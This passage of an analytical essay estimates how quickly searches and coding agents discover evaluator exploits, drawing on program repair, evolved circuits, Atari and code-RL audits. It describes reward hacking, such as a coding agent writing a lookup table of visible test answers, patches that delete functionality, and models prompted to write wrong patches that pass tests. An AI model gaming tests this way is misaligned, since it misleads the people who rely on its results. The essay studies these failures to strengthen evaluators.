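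Ten exploits are too few to estimate the rate very precisely. A standard 95% interval for the mean wait runs from about 375 to 1,440 iterations, which would still be narrow enough to distinguish this search from one with a mean wait of 20 or 20,000 iterations.

The estimate of 690 also assumes that every run has the same constant rate, which the individual times help to check. At a constant rate, about five of the ten exploits would be found in the first 100 iterations and five in the second, so the assumption would look doubtful if nine had been found in the first 100. Even without this assumption, the median wait in this sample is longer than 200 iterations, because only a quarter of the runs had found an exploit by then.

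The mean wait can be estimated from old results even if nobody recorded when each exploit was found. Suppose the researchers inspected only the finished runs and know only that 10 of the 40 contained an exploit. If the rate is constant, the chance that a run has no exploit after 200 iterations is e^(−200/*m*), where *m* is the mean wait. Setting this equal to 30/40 gives *m* = 695, almost the same answer as before. One sentence in a paper giving the number of runs, their length and how many contained an exploit would have been enough for this estimate.

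A project that finds no exploits can still provide a lower bound on the mean wait for one. If all 40 runs had been clean, that would be 8,000 iterations without an exploit, and by the rule of three, the mean wait would be more than about 2,700 iterations.

### Fuzzing, where time to discovery is the result

Software testers already measure this kind of waiting time. Fuzzing is automated testing that feeds a program huge numbers of random or randomly altered inputs and watches for crashes. Many fuzzers closely resemble evolutionary algorithms, because they keep the inputs that reach new parts of the program's code and alter those to make the next ones. Luck makes a large difference, so researchers who compare fuzzers commonly run each one several times on the same program. They stop every run at the same limit, often 24 hours, and record when each run first triggers a given bug. Careful researchers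 treat the runs that never trigger it as censored.

Lehman and colleagues report that the aircraft exploit gave Feldt ideas about using evolution to test software. The overflow that spoiled the experiment was the kind of fault such testing is meant to find. Feldt went on to build a system that evolves test sequences and shows them to a programmer. In a case study, it found tests that revealed faults in both a program and its specification.

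Discovery times are easier to get in fuzzing, though. Researchers are looking for bugs, so they have good reason to record when they found one, and a machine can easily detect a crash and log it as it happens. An evaluator exploit usually looks like a success, so dating one requires a separate test that can tell it from a real solution.

Such a test is often easy to write once the exploit is known, and a researcher can then run it on the existing log. Feldt's simulator returned four values for each landing: the stopping distance, the greatest force in the cable, the greatest force on the hook and the greatest deceleration. If his early runs had saved those values for every program, he could have looked for the first landing with a hook force of zero. A researcher who hasn't saved the candidates can sometimes repeat the run from the same random seed, the number that fixes all its random choices.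 Researchers can also borrow a method from fuzzing and plant a known loophole in the evaluator, with a hidden check that logs the first candidate to use it but never affects the score.

A minimal report on exploits would give the number of runs, including those where no exploit was found, and the number of evaluations in each. For every run with an exploit, it would give the evaluation at which the search first scored one and, separately, when somebody noticed it. It would also explain how the researchers looked for exploits and how many candidates they checked, because "no exploit found" means little if they inspected only the final winner. The count should restart whenever the evaluator changes, and the earlier runs should stay in the report. If the exact evaluation is unknown, a range can still be far more precise than "after several generations". For example, if the candidates are all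 clean at a check at evaluation 4,000 and one contains an exploit at the next check, at 5,000, the first exploit probably appeared between those checks.

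## What do the runs with counts show?

Only a few runs have been published with enough numbers to estimate even roughly when an exploit appeared. The most useful are from Poudel and colleagues, who had a language model evolve programs for shrinking another model's working memory. Some of their runs ended with an exploit and others without one, and in one long run we can narrow the first exploit to a window of about 190 iterations.

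### Programs that kept everything

A language model processing a long prompt stores data about every token in a cache, which can take up as much memory as the model itself. Poudel and colleagues wanted a program that would choose which 83% of the cache to discard so that the model could still answer questions about the prompt. The evaluator tested each candidate program on a small sample of RULER, a benchmark of such questions.

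Each candidate program rated the importance of every token and returned a list of the *k* best. To make the list, it reordered the token positions so that the best *k* came last, then cut off the rest with `[-k:]`. In two runs, the language model left out those five characters, so the program returned every position in a different order. The evaluator didn't check the length of the list, so it kept the whole cache and gave the program the score of 95.6 out of 100 that later made the team suspicious.

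An exploit this small doesn't depend on earlier edits. With it, a program scores 95.6 however badly it rates tokens, because the ratings no longer matter. Poudel and colleagues later restored the missing characters in both programs and tested them with 88% of the cache discarded. One scored 68.2 and the other 27.0. The weaker program may have rated tokens badly all along, or it may have got worse after the exploit, when selection no longer penalised bad ratings. Since almost any parent was one edit away from the exploit, a constant discovery rate is probably a fair approximation here.

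### The parameter sweep

Those two runs were part of a sweep of four, in which Poudel and colleagues tested whether more variety would lead the search to a better family of programs and found that it didn't. The search kept its programs in separate groups, called islands, that periodically exchanged some of their best members. The temperature sets how random the language model's output is. Each run lasted 500 iterations, with one new candidate per iteration. The table also includes an earlier run from the same starting program.

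| Run | Islands | Population limit | Temperature | Share exchanged, and how often | Best score | Kept everything? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Earlier run | 3 | 200 | 0.7 | 15%, every 20 generations | 73.4 | No |
| B-Redux-1 | 9 | 400 | 0.7 | 25%, every 10 | 28.9 | No |
| B-Redux-2 | 9 | 400 | 1.0 | 25%, every 10 | 95.6 | Yes |
| B-Redux-3v1 | 9 | 400 | 1.2 | 25%, every 10 | 20.6 | No |
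| B-Redux-3v2 | 12 | 600 | 0.9 | 30%, every 5 | 95.6 | Yes |

Poudel and colleagues don't give the iteration at which either exploit first appeared, so it could have been the third or the 499th. We can be more confident about the runs marked "No". A program that kept everything would have scored about 95 and become the run's best, so a run whose best score was 28.9 almost certainly never produced such a program.

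The table has only one run at each setting, so it can't show whether moderate temperatures make exploits more likely. Exploits appeared at temperatures of 0.9 and 1.0, but not at 0.7 or 1.2. B-Redux-1, B-Redux-2 and B-Redux-3v1 differ only in temperature, but if each had a 50% chance of finding the exploit whatever its temperature, exactly one of the three would find it in 3 cases out of 8.

B-Redux-3v2 is even harder to interpret, because it has more islands, a higher population limit, a different temperature and more frequent exchanges than the others. If one of those settings did speed up the exploit, we can't tell which from this run. The population limit is the least likely, because it caps how many programs the search keeps, not how many it scores per iteration. Poudel and colleagues also say that only about 12% of new programs passed the first stage of scoring. That is around 60 programs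 over 500 iterations, far below either limit.

A proper test would need many more runs. Reliably telling a setting with a 25% chance of an exploit in 500 iterations from one with a 75% chance would take about 15 runs of each. Poudel and colleagues' longest run took about three weeks for 1,500 iterations, so at that pace the 30 runs would take about 30 weeks on one machine.

If we ignore the differences in settings, the four runs give a rough estimate of the waiting time. Two found the exploit within 500 iterations, which at a constant rate implies a mean wait of about 720 iterations. The 95% interval is very wide, from about 190 to 7,100. The estimate also depends on which runs are counted. Poudel and colleagues describe four other runs of 500 iterations, including the earlier one in the table, and report no exploit in any of them. Some of these had a different starting program, different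 rules about what the language model could edit, or a different benchmark. Counting all eight runs raises the estimate to about 1,740 iterations.

### Between iterations 1,073 and 1,264

Poudel and colleagues also launched three runs of 1,500 iterations, each with 12 islands and a population limit of 600. One finished, but the other two stalled before saving any results, so they provide no data on the waiting time.

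At iteration 1,073, the best program in that run was legitimate. It scored 90.7 on the larger of the evaluator's two samples, about half a point below the best policy the team ever developed. By iteration 1,264, a new program had replaced it with a score of 95.6. The new program used the same exploit as before, in which the language model removed the same five characters, but this time from code it wasn't supposed to edit.

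A program that kept everything would have outscored the legitimate one, so it can't have been among the candidates at iteration 1,073. The first such exploit therefore appeared between iterations 1,074 and 1,264, and elsewhere Poudel and colleagues date the edit to iteration 1,264. A different kind of exploit with a lower score could have appeared earlier without anyone noticing.

1,264 iterations is only slightly slow, even though two of the shorter runs needed at most 500. If the mean wait were 720 iterations, about 23% of runs would still get past iteration 1,073 without an exploit. So this run is compatible with the sweep's discovery rate, and one run isn't enough to tell whether its settings made any difference.

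The search found a good legitimate program before it found the exploit, but Poudel and colleagues' account doesn't show that it had to, because the two programs came from different lineages on different islands. The legitimate program didn't survive the rest of the search, and the team recovered it only by looking back through the run.

According to an appendix, the rules for this run included a check on the number of tokens kept. This doesn't fit the rest of the account, because a working check would have treated the exploit as invalid output and given it no score. Presumably the evaluator didn't enforce the rule.

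### The Q*bert bugs

In the video game Q*bert, the player hops around a pyramid of platforms while avoiding enemies. *Back to Basics* (Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter, 2018) tested a simple evolution strategy from the 1970s on Q*bert and seven other Atari games. In each iteration, the program made 798 copies of a neural network, added random noise to each copy's 1.7 million weights, and had each copy play one game. It then combined the 50 best copies into the network for the next iteration.

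One of the resulting networks completed the first level of Q*bert and then hopped around apparently at random. The platforms blinked and the score climbed to nearly a million, when the game should have moved on to the next level. According to Lehman and colleagues, the previous record for such programs was around 24,000, and the game's original developers hadn't known about the bug.

Chrabaszcz and colleagues did three runs per game, each for ten hours on 400 processors. They saved the network after two hours (or after a billion frames of play, if that came sooner) and again at the end, and tested each saved network on 30 games. At the early save, the three Q*bert networks averaged 8,000, 6,625 and 5,850 points. At the end, they averaged 263,242, 16,673 and 5,137. Only the 263,242 average is high enough to involve the blinking platforms, so none of the three runs was using that bug at the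 early save and one was using it by the end.

The change therefore came between roughly 800 and 4,000 processor-hours into the run. The number of evaluations is less certain, because Chrabaszcz and colleagues say only that their runs reached "up to thousands" of iterations. Each thousand iterations takes 798,000 games. If the successful run lasted a thousand iterations, its network learned to exploit the bug after between about 160,000 and 800,000 games.

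Even this window might not contain the first exploit. The saved network is a blend of many copies, and a single noisy copy could have triggered the bug earlier without changing the blend much. Luck also affects whether a copy triggers the bug. The final network triggered it in only 8 of its 30 test games, which began with slightly different delays. Each copy's score came from a single game, so a copy as capable of using the bug as the final network would have missed it about three times out of four.

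Chrabaszcz and colleagues describe another odd strategy, in which the player jumps off the pyramid to lure an enemy into following. They think the points for killing the enemy earn back the lost life, which would make this a legitimate if unattractive way to play. Lehman and colleagues call it a known bug in which the game doesn't count the jump as a lost life. Neither group reports when the search found the strategy.

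### Thompson's circuit

*An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics* (Thompson, 1997) gives a much fuller timeline than either of those cases, but its result may not be an exploit. Thompson wanted a circuit that could tell a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone. The search used 100 cells in a corner of a reconfigurable chip, with 1,800 bits specifying what each cell did and how it connected to its neighbours. The circuit had no clock, so it had to distinguish the tones using components that respond in a few nanoseconds, about 100,000 times faster than the signals. Many people thought that was impossible.

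Thompson tested every candidate on the real chip for five seconds, with a population of 50. He photographed the output of the best circuit at intervals:

- At generation 0, the output was constant, whatever the input.
- By generation 220, or about 11,000 evaluations, the circuit was mostly copying its input to its output.
- By generation 650, it treated the two tones differently.
- By generation 2,800, the only remaining defect was rapid glitching on one of the tones.
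- By generation 3,500, the output looked perfect, apart from occasional spikes that didn't show up in the photograph.
- By about generation 4,100, or 205,000 evaluations, the spikes had gone.

Thompson stopped the search at generation 5,000, roughly a thousand generations after the last visible improvement, and, in his own words, "arbitrarily" chose that generation's best circuit. People usually cite this stopping point as the number of generations the circuit took.

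Thompson found that the circuit needed only 32 of its cells, and that some of these had no connection through which they could affect the output. Holding those cells at a constant value still made the circuit worse, so they must have influenced their neighbours in some other way, perhaps through the power supply or electromagnetic coupling. The circuit also made mistakes when he warmed the chip with a light bulb or cooled it by opening the laboratory windows.

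Whether this is an exploit depends on what Thompson intended. He wanted to find out what evolution could do if it was free to use the physics of the silicon, and the circuit did tell the tones apart. Lehman and colleagues list it among valid solutions that exceeded expectations. That seems right to me, though an engineer who needed a thousand working copies would disagree. If Thompson had wanted a design that would work on any chip of the same type, his evaluator would have had a gap, because it tested every candidate on one corner of one chip.

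The evidence that the circuit depended on one chip is also weaker than most accounts suggest. Lehman and colleagues write that it exploited manufacturing peculiarities of that particular chip. In this paper, Thompson raised that possibility but didn't try a second chip. He moved the final population to another region of the same chip, where the best circuit's score fell by about 7%. A different member of the population came within 0.1% of a perfect score there, and after 100 more generations the search recovered perfect performance.

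Nobody recorded when the circuit began to rely on local quirks. The photographs show that by generation 220 the output contained oscillations too fast for the chip's normal digital switching. The search was therefore already using the chip in ways its designers hadn't intended, though the circuit may not yet have relied on local quirks.

Thompson's paper briefly mentions a clear exploit. His score compared the circuit's average output for the two tones, and the measuring equipment responded slightly differently to each. A circuit that wired its input to its output could therefore score above zero, and the search got stuck on such circuits. Thompson fixed this by giving the two tones weights that differ by less than 1%. He doesn't say how many generations the exploit took to appear, and the published run began after the fix.

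### A gap that widens

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) gave coding agents 30 large programming tasks, such as writing a database or a compiler. The agents could see and run one set of tests, which checked features separately. A hidden set checked the same features in combination. The study measured the gap between the two pass rates at each step of the search, but not the time to first exploit.

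The typical gap stayed above zero throughout the search. For the agents Codex and Claude Code, it started small and grew in the later steps. The worst tenth of cases often got worse as the search continued. A search method that always kept the best program so far had a flatter typical gap, but it never reached zero.

A run has at most one first discovery, but its gap can rise or fall at every step. Suppose ten runs all find an exploit at step 5, when it is worth 10 points, and then refine it until it is worth 40 points at step 100. The average gap quadruples between those steps, even though no run makes a new discovery.

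The gap also includes failures that aren't exploits in the sense used here. Zhao and colleagues inspected the programs by hand and found that deliberate exploits were rare. Most often, an agent had written features that worked separately but not together, which can also happen in an ordinary unfinished program. One database, for example, passed all of the visible tests but only 35% of the hidden ones.

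Zhao and colleagues did find one unmistakable exploit. An agent asked to write a C compiler instead wrote a 2,900-line table that recognised the visible test programs and returned stored answers. It passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same search, as in Poudel and colleagues' long run, the agent had written a genuine program, a compiler that passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The search method selected programs by visible score alone, so it chose the table. Zhao and colleagues don't give the step at which the table appeared.

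In an earlier study by the same team, included as an appendix, agents spent 100 steps speeding up 43 small routines for graphics processors. The researchers counted a result as reward hacking if the routine ran faster by itself but didn't speed up the training of a full model. By this definition, 26.4% of tasks showed reward hacking at step 10 and 57.8% at step 100.

If the two percentages are the shares of searches that had found their first exploit, the rate would have to differ a lot between tasks, because at a constant rate, 26.4% by step 10 would mean about 95% by step 100. Alternatively, some searches may have found an exploit and later replaced it with a real improvement, which would lower the count. Some of the routines may also have been real improvements that were too small to affect training. We can't tell which of these explanations is right from the two percentages alone.

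### How far apart the cases are

| Case | Population | Length of each run | Runs | What we know about timing | What is missing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Poudel and colleagues, sweep | 9 or 12 islands, limit of 400 or 600 | 500 iterations | 4 | Exploit within 500 iterations in two runs | The iteration in either run |
| Poudel and colleagues, long run | 12 islands, limit of 600 | 1,500 iterations | 3, of which 2 stalled | Exploit at iteration 1,074 to 1,264 | How far the stalled runs got |
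| Q*bert, blinking platforms | 798 per iteration | 4,000 processor-hours | 3 | In one run, after the early save | Iterations and games played |
| Thompson's circuit | 50 | 5,000 generations, about 250,000 evaluations | 1 | Working circuit at about generation 4,100 | When it began to rely on local quirks |
| Zhao and colleagues, graphics routines | One search tree per run | 100 steps | 3 per task, model and configuration | Hacking on 26.4% of tasks at step 10 and 57.8% at step 100 | The step of the first exploit in any run |

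Two of the cache programs took at most 500 evaluations, and the Q*bert bug probably took more than 100,000, so the slowest case probably took at least 200 times as many evaluations as the quickest.

The ranking depends on the unit, though. The Q*bert bug appeared within ten hours, while 500 iterations of the cache search would take about a week at the long run's pace. An evaluation also represents a different amount of searching in each case. In the cache search it tests a program edit by a language model that has read a lot of code, and in the Q*bert search it tests random noise added to 1.7 million numbers. Removing five characters is also a much simpler change than learning to finish a level of Q*bert and then trigger a bug. Because the task, evaluator, encoding and exploit all differ, comparing these cases can't show what made any of them fast or slow.

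Comparisons within one project are more reliable. Chrabaszcz and colleagues, for example, also ran a different evolution strategy on Q*bert three times with the same budget, and none of those runs scored anywhere near as high as the run that found the bug. The comparison is fair, but it is weak evidence. If the two methods were equally likely to find the bug and only one of the six runs found it, that run was equally likely to come from either method. Oved and colleagues examined a much larger sample of 600 logged runs.

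## Does a more thorough evaluator slow discovery?

A more thorough evaluator should slow discovery because it leaves fewer exploits to find. How much it slows discovery depends on which exploits it rejects. Suppose each evaluation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of finding an easy exploit and a 1 in 100,000 chance of finding each of ten obscure ones. The average wait for the first exploit is about 910 evaluations. Adding a check that rejects all ten obscure exploits raises the wait to 1,000 evaluations, while adding one that rejects only the easy exploit raises it to 10,000.

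Nobody seems to have published a direct test, which would run the same search many times against a weak evaluator and a strict one and log the first exploit in every run. Researchers have mostly measured what fraction of passing candidates are wrong, which is a different quantity. Suppose a program that repairs software stops at the first patch that passes the tests. Each evaluation has a 1/1,000 chance of finding a wrong patch that passes and a 1/100,000 chance of finding a correct one, so about 99% of the patches it returns are wrong. If stricter tests make wrong patches ten times less likely to pass, about 91% of the returned patches are still wrong, but the average wait for a wrong patch rises from 1,000 evaluations to 10,000. A study could therefore find that stricter tests barely improve the patches even when they slow exploits a lot.

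### More tests, or a test of something else

GenProg shows why the number of tests is a poor guide to what an evaluator covers. It evolves patches for buggy software by randomly deleting code or copying it from elsewhere in the program, then selecting for patches that pass more tests.

Lehman and colleagues describe a trial at MIT Lincoln Laboratory in which GenProg had to repair a faulty sorting program. The tests checked whether the output was in order. GenProg produced a program that always returned an empty list, which counts as being in order whatever the input, so testing it on a thousand more lists wouldn't have helped. One check that the output contained the same numbers as the input would have rejected it. More lists would help against other exploits, such as a program that sorts only short lists correctly.

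In another project, the researchers limited how much processor time a candidate could use. GenProg produced programs that slept forever, which used almost none. A stricter limit would have favoured these programs even more. The evaluator had a similar gap in the run where a candidate deleted the target files. Adding more target files would not have closed it, because the candidate could have deleted those too. The researchers eventually got working repairs by changing the score or forbidding certain behaviour.

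Evaluators still have gaps of this kind. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* (2026) cites a bug report about WorkArena, a set of office tasks for AI agents. According to the report, the program that checks for deletion of the right record would also accept an agent that deleted unrelated ones. Adding more deletion tasks with the same checker wouldn't close the gap.

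### How often passing patches were wrong

GenProg's developers reported patches for 55 of 105 defects in large C programs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems*, Qi, Long and colleagues (2015) ran the 414 patches on the original test inputs. Only 110 gave the right outputs, and only 5 of those were correct repairs.

Most of the other 304 had passed because the test scripts barely checked the output. For libtiff, an image library, 73 of the 78 scripts checked only that the program had exited without reporting an error. These scripts let through 137 patches that produced wrong output. For PHP, the script that ran the tests was written in PHP and ran on the patched version, so a patch could break the script in a way that looked like success.

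Most of the 110 patches that did produce the right outputs used a simpler exploit. All but six were equivalent to deleting some functionality or exiting early. Typically, only one test used the buggy feature, so removing the feature made that test pass without breaking the others. One patch removed a faulty check for integer overflow, which restored an old security hole.

Qi and colleagues then wrote Kali, a deliberately crude repair program that can only remove functionality. With corrected test scripts, it found passing patches for 27 of the 105 defects, usually in under an hour. Three of these patches were correct and the other 24 were exploits. Kali had no more than 1,700 candidates for each of the 27 defects, so a search of the same candidates would need at most 1,700 evaluations to find its first exploit for any of the 24, provided it never tried the same candidate twice. This is only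 an upper limit, but it is much closer to a measure of discovery time than the share of wrong patches is.

Qi and colleagues also tested what happens when the evaluator improves. They corrected the scripts, added tests that exposed the known wrong patches, and repeated every GenProg run that had produced a wrong patch, using the same random seed. This was about 400 runs, if each had produced one patch. The reruns produced 13 new patches for two defects, all wrong. After they added a test for each of those defects and ran GenProg again, it produced no patches.

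Better tests reduced the number of runs that ended in an exploit. Some of the drop comes from how Qi and colleagues chose the runs, since all of them had found an exploit the first time, and a rerun that goes differently under the new tests is no more likely to find one than any other run. The reruns also don't tell us how long the search takes to find an exploit under the better tests, because the ones that found nothing are censored, and without their lengths in evaluations we can't use them to set a lower bound. GenProg didn't find additional correct patches once the wrong ones stopped passing, perhaps because its edits couldn't produce correct ones.

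### Does test coverage predict wrong patches?

Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015), in *Is the Cure Worse than the Disease?*, varied how many tests GenProg was given. They collected 762 buggy versions of six small C programs that students had written for an introductory programming course. For each version, they gave GenProg 25%, 50%, 75% or all of the instructor's tests, and tried 20 times at each level. Of the 60,960 attempts, 25.8% produced a patch that passed the tests provided. They then ran the patches on a separate set of tests that GenProg hadn't seen.

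GenProg's patches passed more of the unseen tests when it was given more of the instructor's tests. This trend was very unlikely to be due to chance, but it explained little of the variation between patches. Even the largest sets had only six to nine tests per program, so a 25% sample had two or three.

The source of the tests mattered too. The instructor wrote 42 tests across the six programs from the written requirements, dividing the possible inputs into types and testing one of each. The second set had 53 tests, mostly from a tool that generates inputs to exercise every branch of a model solution. Patches that GenProg evolved against the instructor's tests did much better on the generated tests than patches evolved against the generated tests did on the instructor's. This suggests that a smaller set of tests written from the requirements can be more useful than a larger set written from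 the code. However, the two groups of patches faced different unseen tests, so part of the difference could be that the instructor's tests were harder to pass.

The results were weaker on professional software. Motwani, Soto and colleagues, in *Quality of Automated Program Repair on Real-World Defects*, tried four repair programs on 357 defects from five Java projects. Larger test suites led to better patches and suites with higher coverage led to worse ones, but both effects were extremely small.

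In that study, coverage means how much of the code runs during the tests. Evaluator coverage, the share of the requirements that the evaluator checks, can be low even when every line runs. The libtiff scripts could have run the whole library and still missed a wrong image, because they didn't check the image. So the Java result doesn't show that checking more requirements is useless. *Test Case Generation for Program Repair* (2017), which studied 224 Java bugs, found that automatically generated tests could change which patch the search returned but weren't effective at turning wrong patches into correct ones. In such cases the extra tests may block one exploit and leave the search to find another. That would take longer, but a count of wrong patches wouldn't show the delay.

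Long and Rinard (2016) came closer to measuring how many exploits a test suite leaves in *An Analysis of the Search Spaces*. They studied the candidate patches available to two repair programs on 69 defects from eight projects. In most of the projects, wrong patches that passed the tests outnumbered correct ones by hundreds to one, and sometimes by a thousand to one. For PHP, the ratio was only tens to one. Long and Rinard attribute the difference to PHP's test suite, which had about ten times as many tests as any of the others.

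If the number of correct patches is about the same everywhere, PHP has roughly a tenth as many exploits, so a random search through the same number of candidates would take about ten times as long to find one. With 20 wrong patches for every correct one, the search would still find a wrong patch first about 95% of the time. PHP is also only one project, and it differs from the others in more than its tests.

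An evaluator can also become stricter without new expected outputs. *Identifying Patch Correctness in Test-Based Program Repair* (2017) added a check on patches that had already passed the tests, which blocked 56.3% of the wrong ones and none of the correct ones. If the search had been equally likely to find each wrong patch, the check would have made the average time to find one that still passed about 2.3 times as long. The increase would have been smaller if the check mostly blocked wrong patches that the search rarely found.

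The closest evidence to a measured slowdown is a correlation that Motwani, Sankaranarayanan and colleagues found. Repair programs were less likely to produce any passing patch for a defect with many relevant tests, though the suite's code coverage made no difference. In a search with a time limit, slower discovery would have this effect, but so would slower tests, because the search would score fewer candidates per hour. Defects with many tests may also be harder to fix.

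### Weak tests in 2026

Today's coding models learn partly from tests like these. In reinforcement learning on code, a model writes a program, a test suite checks it, and training makes the model more likely to write programs that pass. *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments* (Rajan, 2026) examined how often such tests accept a wrong solution.

Rajan took 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of real bugs in Python projects, and prompted a language model to write patches that passed the tests without fixing the bug. Rajan gave the model the tests and part of the correct fix, and allowed up to three patches per task. Rajan then ran each passing patch alongside the correct fix to confirm that the two behaved differently. Claude Sonnet 4 found an exploit on 22.4% of the tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 found one on an average of 57.8% across three runs.

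The tests were the same for both models, so Sonnet 4 missed many available exploits. The discovery rate therefore depends on what generates the candidates as well as on the evaluator. The models needed few attempts because they were trying to cheat and had plenty of help. When Rajan hid the correct fix from Sonnet 5.5, its success rate fell to 32%. A blind search would presumably take far longer.

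Rajan also looked at patches from ordinary training data, where nobody had asked for an exploit. Of 873 that had passed their tests, 19.4% behaved differently from the correct fix on a case that the bug report described. Many of these differences were harmless, and a reviewing model judged 6.9% of the 873 to be wrong fixes. A second model agreed on most of these but judged more patches wrong overall. No human checked the labels. The 6.9% is the share of successes that were false, so we can't infer from it how many attempts came before the first false success.

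Even a large repair effort can leave exploits behind. The maintainers of another benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, spent 404 engineer-hours repairing or retiring 480 of its 731 tasks. Rajan attacked 100 tasks from the new version and found exploits in 23. Since Rajan didn't run the same attack on the old version, we don't know how many exploits the work removed.

Added tests can also reject correct fixes. When Rajan had a language model write tests to block known exploits, 61.9% of those that ran properly also rejected the correct fix. With such a test in place, the search can succeed only through another exploit. Rajan's procedure discards these tests. For 290 of 324 wrong fixes in a larger set of training data, it produced a test that rejected the wrong fix and accepted the correct one.

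*When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (Zhang, 2026) reports a controlled comparison of a weak and a strong evaluator, though with reinforcement learning instead of evolution. Zhang trained small language models on 250 short programming tasks. The weak evaluator based the reward on about 3 tests per task, and the strong one on about 105. Zhang did five runs of 400 steps with each evaluator.

With the weak tests, false passes (programs that passed the 3 tests but failed the larger set) made up as large a share of passes in the first training steps as they did later. The untrained models already produced the same wrong outputs, so they didn't have to discover them during training. About half of the false passes in the main experiment were wrong programs, and the rest were mostly due to quirks of the tests.

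For an exploit that the generator produces from the start, the waiting time in attempts is one divided by the exploit's share of ordinary output. Zhang estimated where the false passes would be by drawing 16 programs per task before training. If 4 of the 16 pass falsely, the wait for the first one is about four attempts. Researchers could do the same before an evolutionary run to find exploits a single edit from the starting program, but this wouldn't reveal those that need several steps.

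The comparison doesn't give a waiting time for the strong tests because they can never reward a false pass, which Zhang defined as a program that fails them. Some wrong programs may pass both sets of tests, but this method can't count them. With the stronger tests, the models ended only 0.2 percentage points ahead on new tasks.

How much a checker slows the search depends on whether its mistakes are spread out or concentrated. *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers* cites an audit of KernelBench, a test of code for graphics processors, whose checker missed 16.9% of known faults. If those faults were equally easy to reach, a search would take about six times as long to get one past the checker as it would with no checker. The same paper cites an audit of MathConstruct, whose checkers accepted all 127 invalid mathematical objects that the auditors could test, so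 they wouldn't slow a search for that kind of exploit at all.

### When one fix leads to another exploit

When researchers close a gap in an evaluator, the search sometimes finds another. This happened with Peter Krcah's jumping creatures, William Punch's carbon atoms and Charles Ofria's self-copying programs. If later exploits generally took longer to appear, that would be good evidence that stricter evaluators slow discovery, but Lehman and colleagues give no times for these cases.

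We might expect a more thorough evaluator to slow discovery if the researcher adds a check and changes nothing else. Every exploit that passes the stricter evaluator would also have passed the old one, so a random search can't, on average, find one sooner.

Krcah instead replaced the score. The new score ruled out his motionless towers but rewarded tall creatures for toppling over, which improved the apparent jumps nearly tenfold. There is no reason to assume that this second exploit was harder to find than the first. Tall bodies were useful for both, so a population that already contained towers might have been only a few changes away from the second.

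In Ofria's case, the second exploit was a weaker version of the first. Once he randomised the test inputs, an organism that did the speed-boosting tasks half the time had a 50% chance of passing, and could then copy itself faster. He finally succeeded by tracking copying rates along each family line and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. This measured what he cared about directly, whereas the earlier versions relied on one test of each mutant.

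The wait for the next exploit also depends on whether the researcher restarts the search. A new random population has to find the exploit from scratch, while a population left over from the previous run may already be close to it. Anyone comparing the first and second waits would need to start both searches the same way.

### Checking each candidate for exploits

Some recent program-evolution systems look for exploits during the search. The method that takes the least compute is to check a property that every valid output must have. In the cache experiment by Poudel and colleagues, a check on the length of the returned list would have caught the programs that kept everything.

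Ishibashi and colleagues used a second language model to review the candidates. The task was to fit 26 circles into a square with sides of length 1 and make the sum of their radii as large as possible. The best known sum is about 2.636. After a candidate received its score, the reviewer read the code and decided whether it really packed circles or exploited the scorer. The search couldn't use rejected candidates as parents. Every run had the same token budget. The table shows averages over two runs, except for the best score, which is the better of the two.

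| Model writing the programs | Reviewer? | Candidates per run | Rejected as exploits | Best valid score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | Yes | 338 | 7.8% | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | No | 452 | | 2.63599 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | Yes | 101 | 0% | 2.62721 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Mini | No | 110 | | 2.63586 |

Without a reviewer, the stronger model's runs produced false scores above ten billion. Ishibashi and colleagues afterwards ignored any score above 3, and the best valid result was then the same with and without the reviewer. The reviewer used tokens, and the stronger model produced about a quarter fewer candidates when the reviewer was on. In another pair of runs, in which the stronger model could also consult a database of earlier attempts, the reviewer rejected 16.6% of the candidates.

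These rejection rates roughly indicate the waiting time for the first exploit. The share of exploits in a run usually overstates the discovery rate, because one exploit can have hundreds of descendants. Here the rejected candidates had no descendants, so each one was closer to a separate discovery. If they were spread evenly through the run, the first would have appeared after about 13 candidates at a rate of 7.8%, and after about 6 at 16.6%. Ishibashi and colleagues don't report when the first one appeared or how often the reviewer, which was always the weaker of the two models, was wrong.

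A reviewer that acts after scoring stops exploits from spreading, which could greatly reduce the number in a run without changing how soon the search first scores one. If we count the reviewer as part of the evaluator, the relevant time is the wait for an exploit that gets past both scoring and review. A reviewer that missed one exploit in ten at random would make that wait ten times longer. A reviewer that always missed a particular kind of exploit would give no protection against that kind, however many candidates it read.

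Rajan's audit gives some reason for caution about such reviewers. In it, a language model judged whether newly written tests would block known exploits, and the tests were then run to check. The model predicted that the test would block the exploit in 61 cases where the run gave a clear result, and it was wrong in 30 of them. The error rate may not carry over to spotting exploits in programs, which is a different task.

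### Exploits that are harder to notice

An objection to stricter evaluators is that they may remove the obvious exploits and leave the subtle ones. A researcher would easily notice that a score of ten billion for packing circles is wrong, but a false score of 2.64 would look like a small improvement on the record.

Suppose a search finds an obvious exploit at a rate of 1/1,000 evaluations and a subtle one at 1/20,000, and runs for 10,000 evaluations. It finds the obvious exploit first in about 95% of runs. The researcher notices it, adds a check and starts again. Now 39% of runs find the subtle exploit and the rest find none. The first exploit takes about 20 times longer to find, but a run is about eight times as likely (39% rather than 5%) to end with an exploit that nobody notices. Later runs are therefore less likely to contain an exploit, but their good scores are less trustworthy than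 they seem to a researcher who has just improved the evaluator.

The recent audits support only part of this objection. Zhang found that the wrong programs mostly read like honest attempts, but they had passed just three tests, so exploits can be hard to notice even when the evaluator isn't strict. And some of the exploits that Rajan found in the repaired SWE-bench Pro were easy to recognise from the code. One patch was supposed to rewrite database queries but instead contained a table of the 16 queries in the tests. Another was supposed to add a security option that rejects untrusted arguments, but it rejected only the two used in the tests. On another 35 of the 100 tasks, however, a patch passed and Rajan's checks were inconclusive about whether it was correct.

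## Does a more expressive search space speed discovery?

A more expressive search space speeds discovery when it makes new exploits reachable, but slows it when the search uses evaluations on useless additions. Published studies give clear examples of newly reachable exploits and some counts that show both effects, but none measure the time to first exploit.

### Reach and dilution

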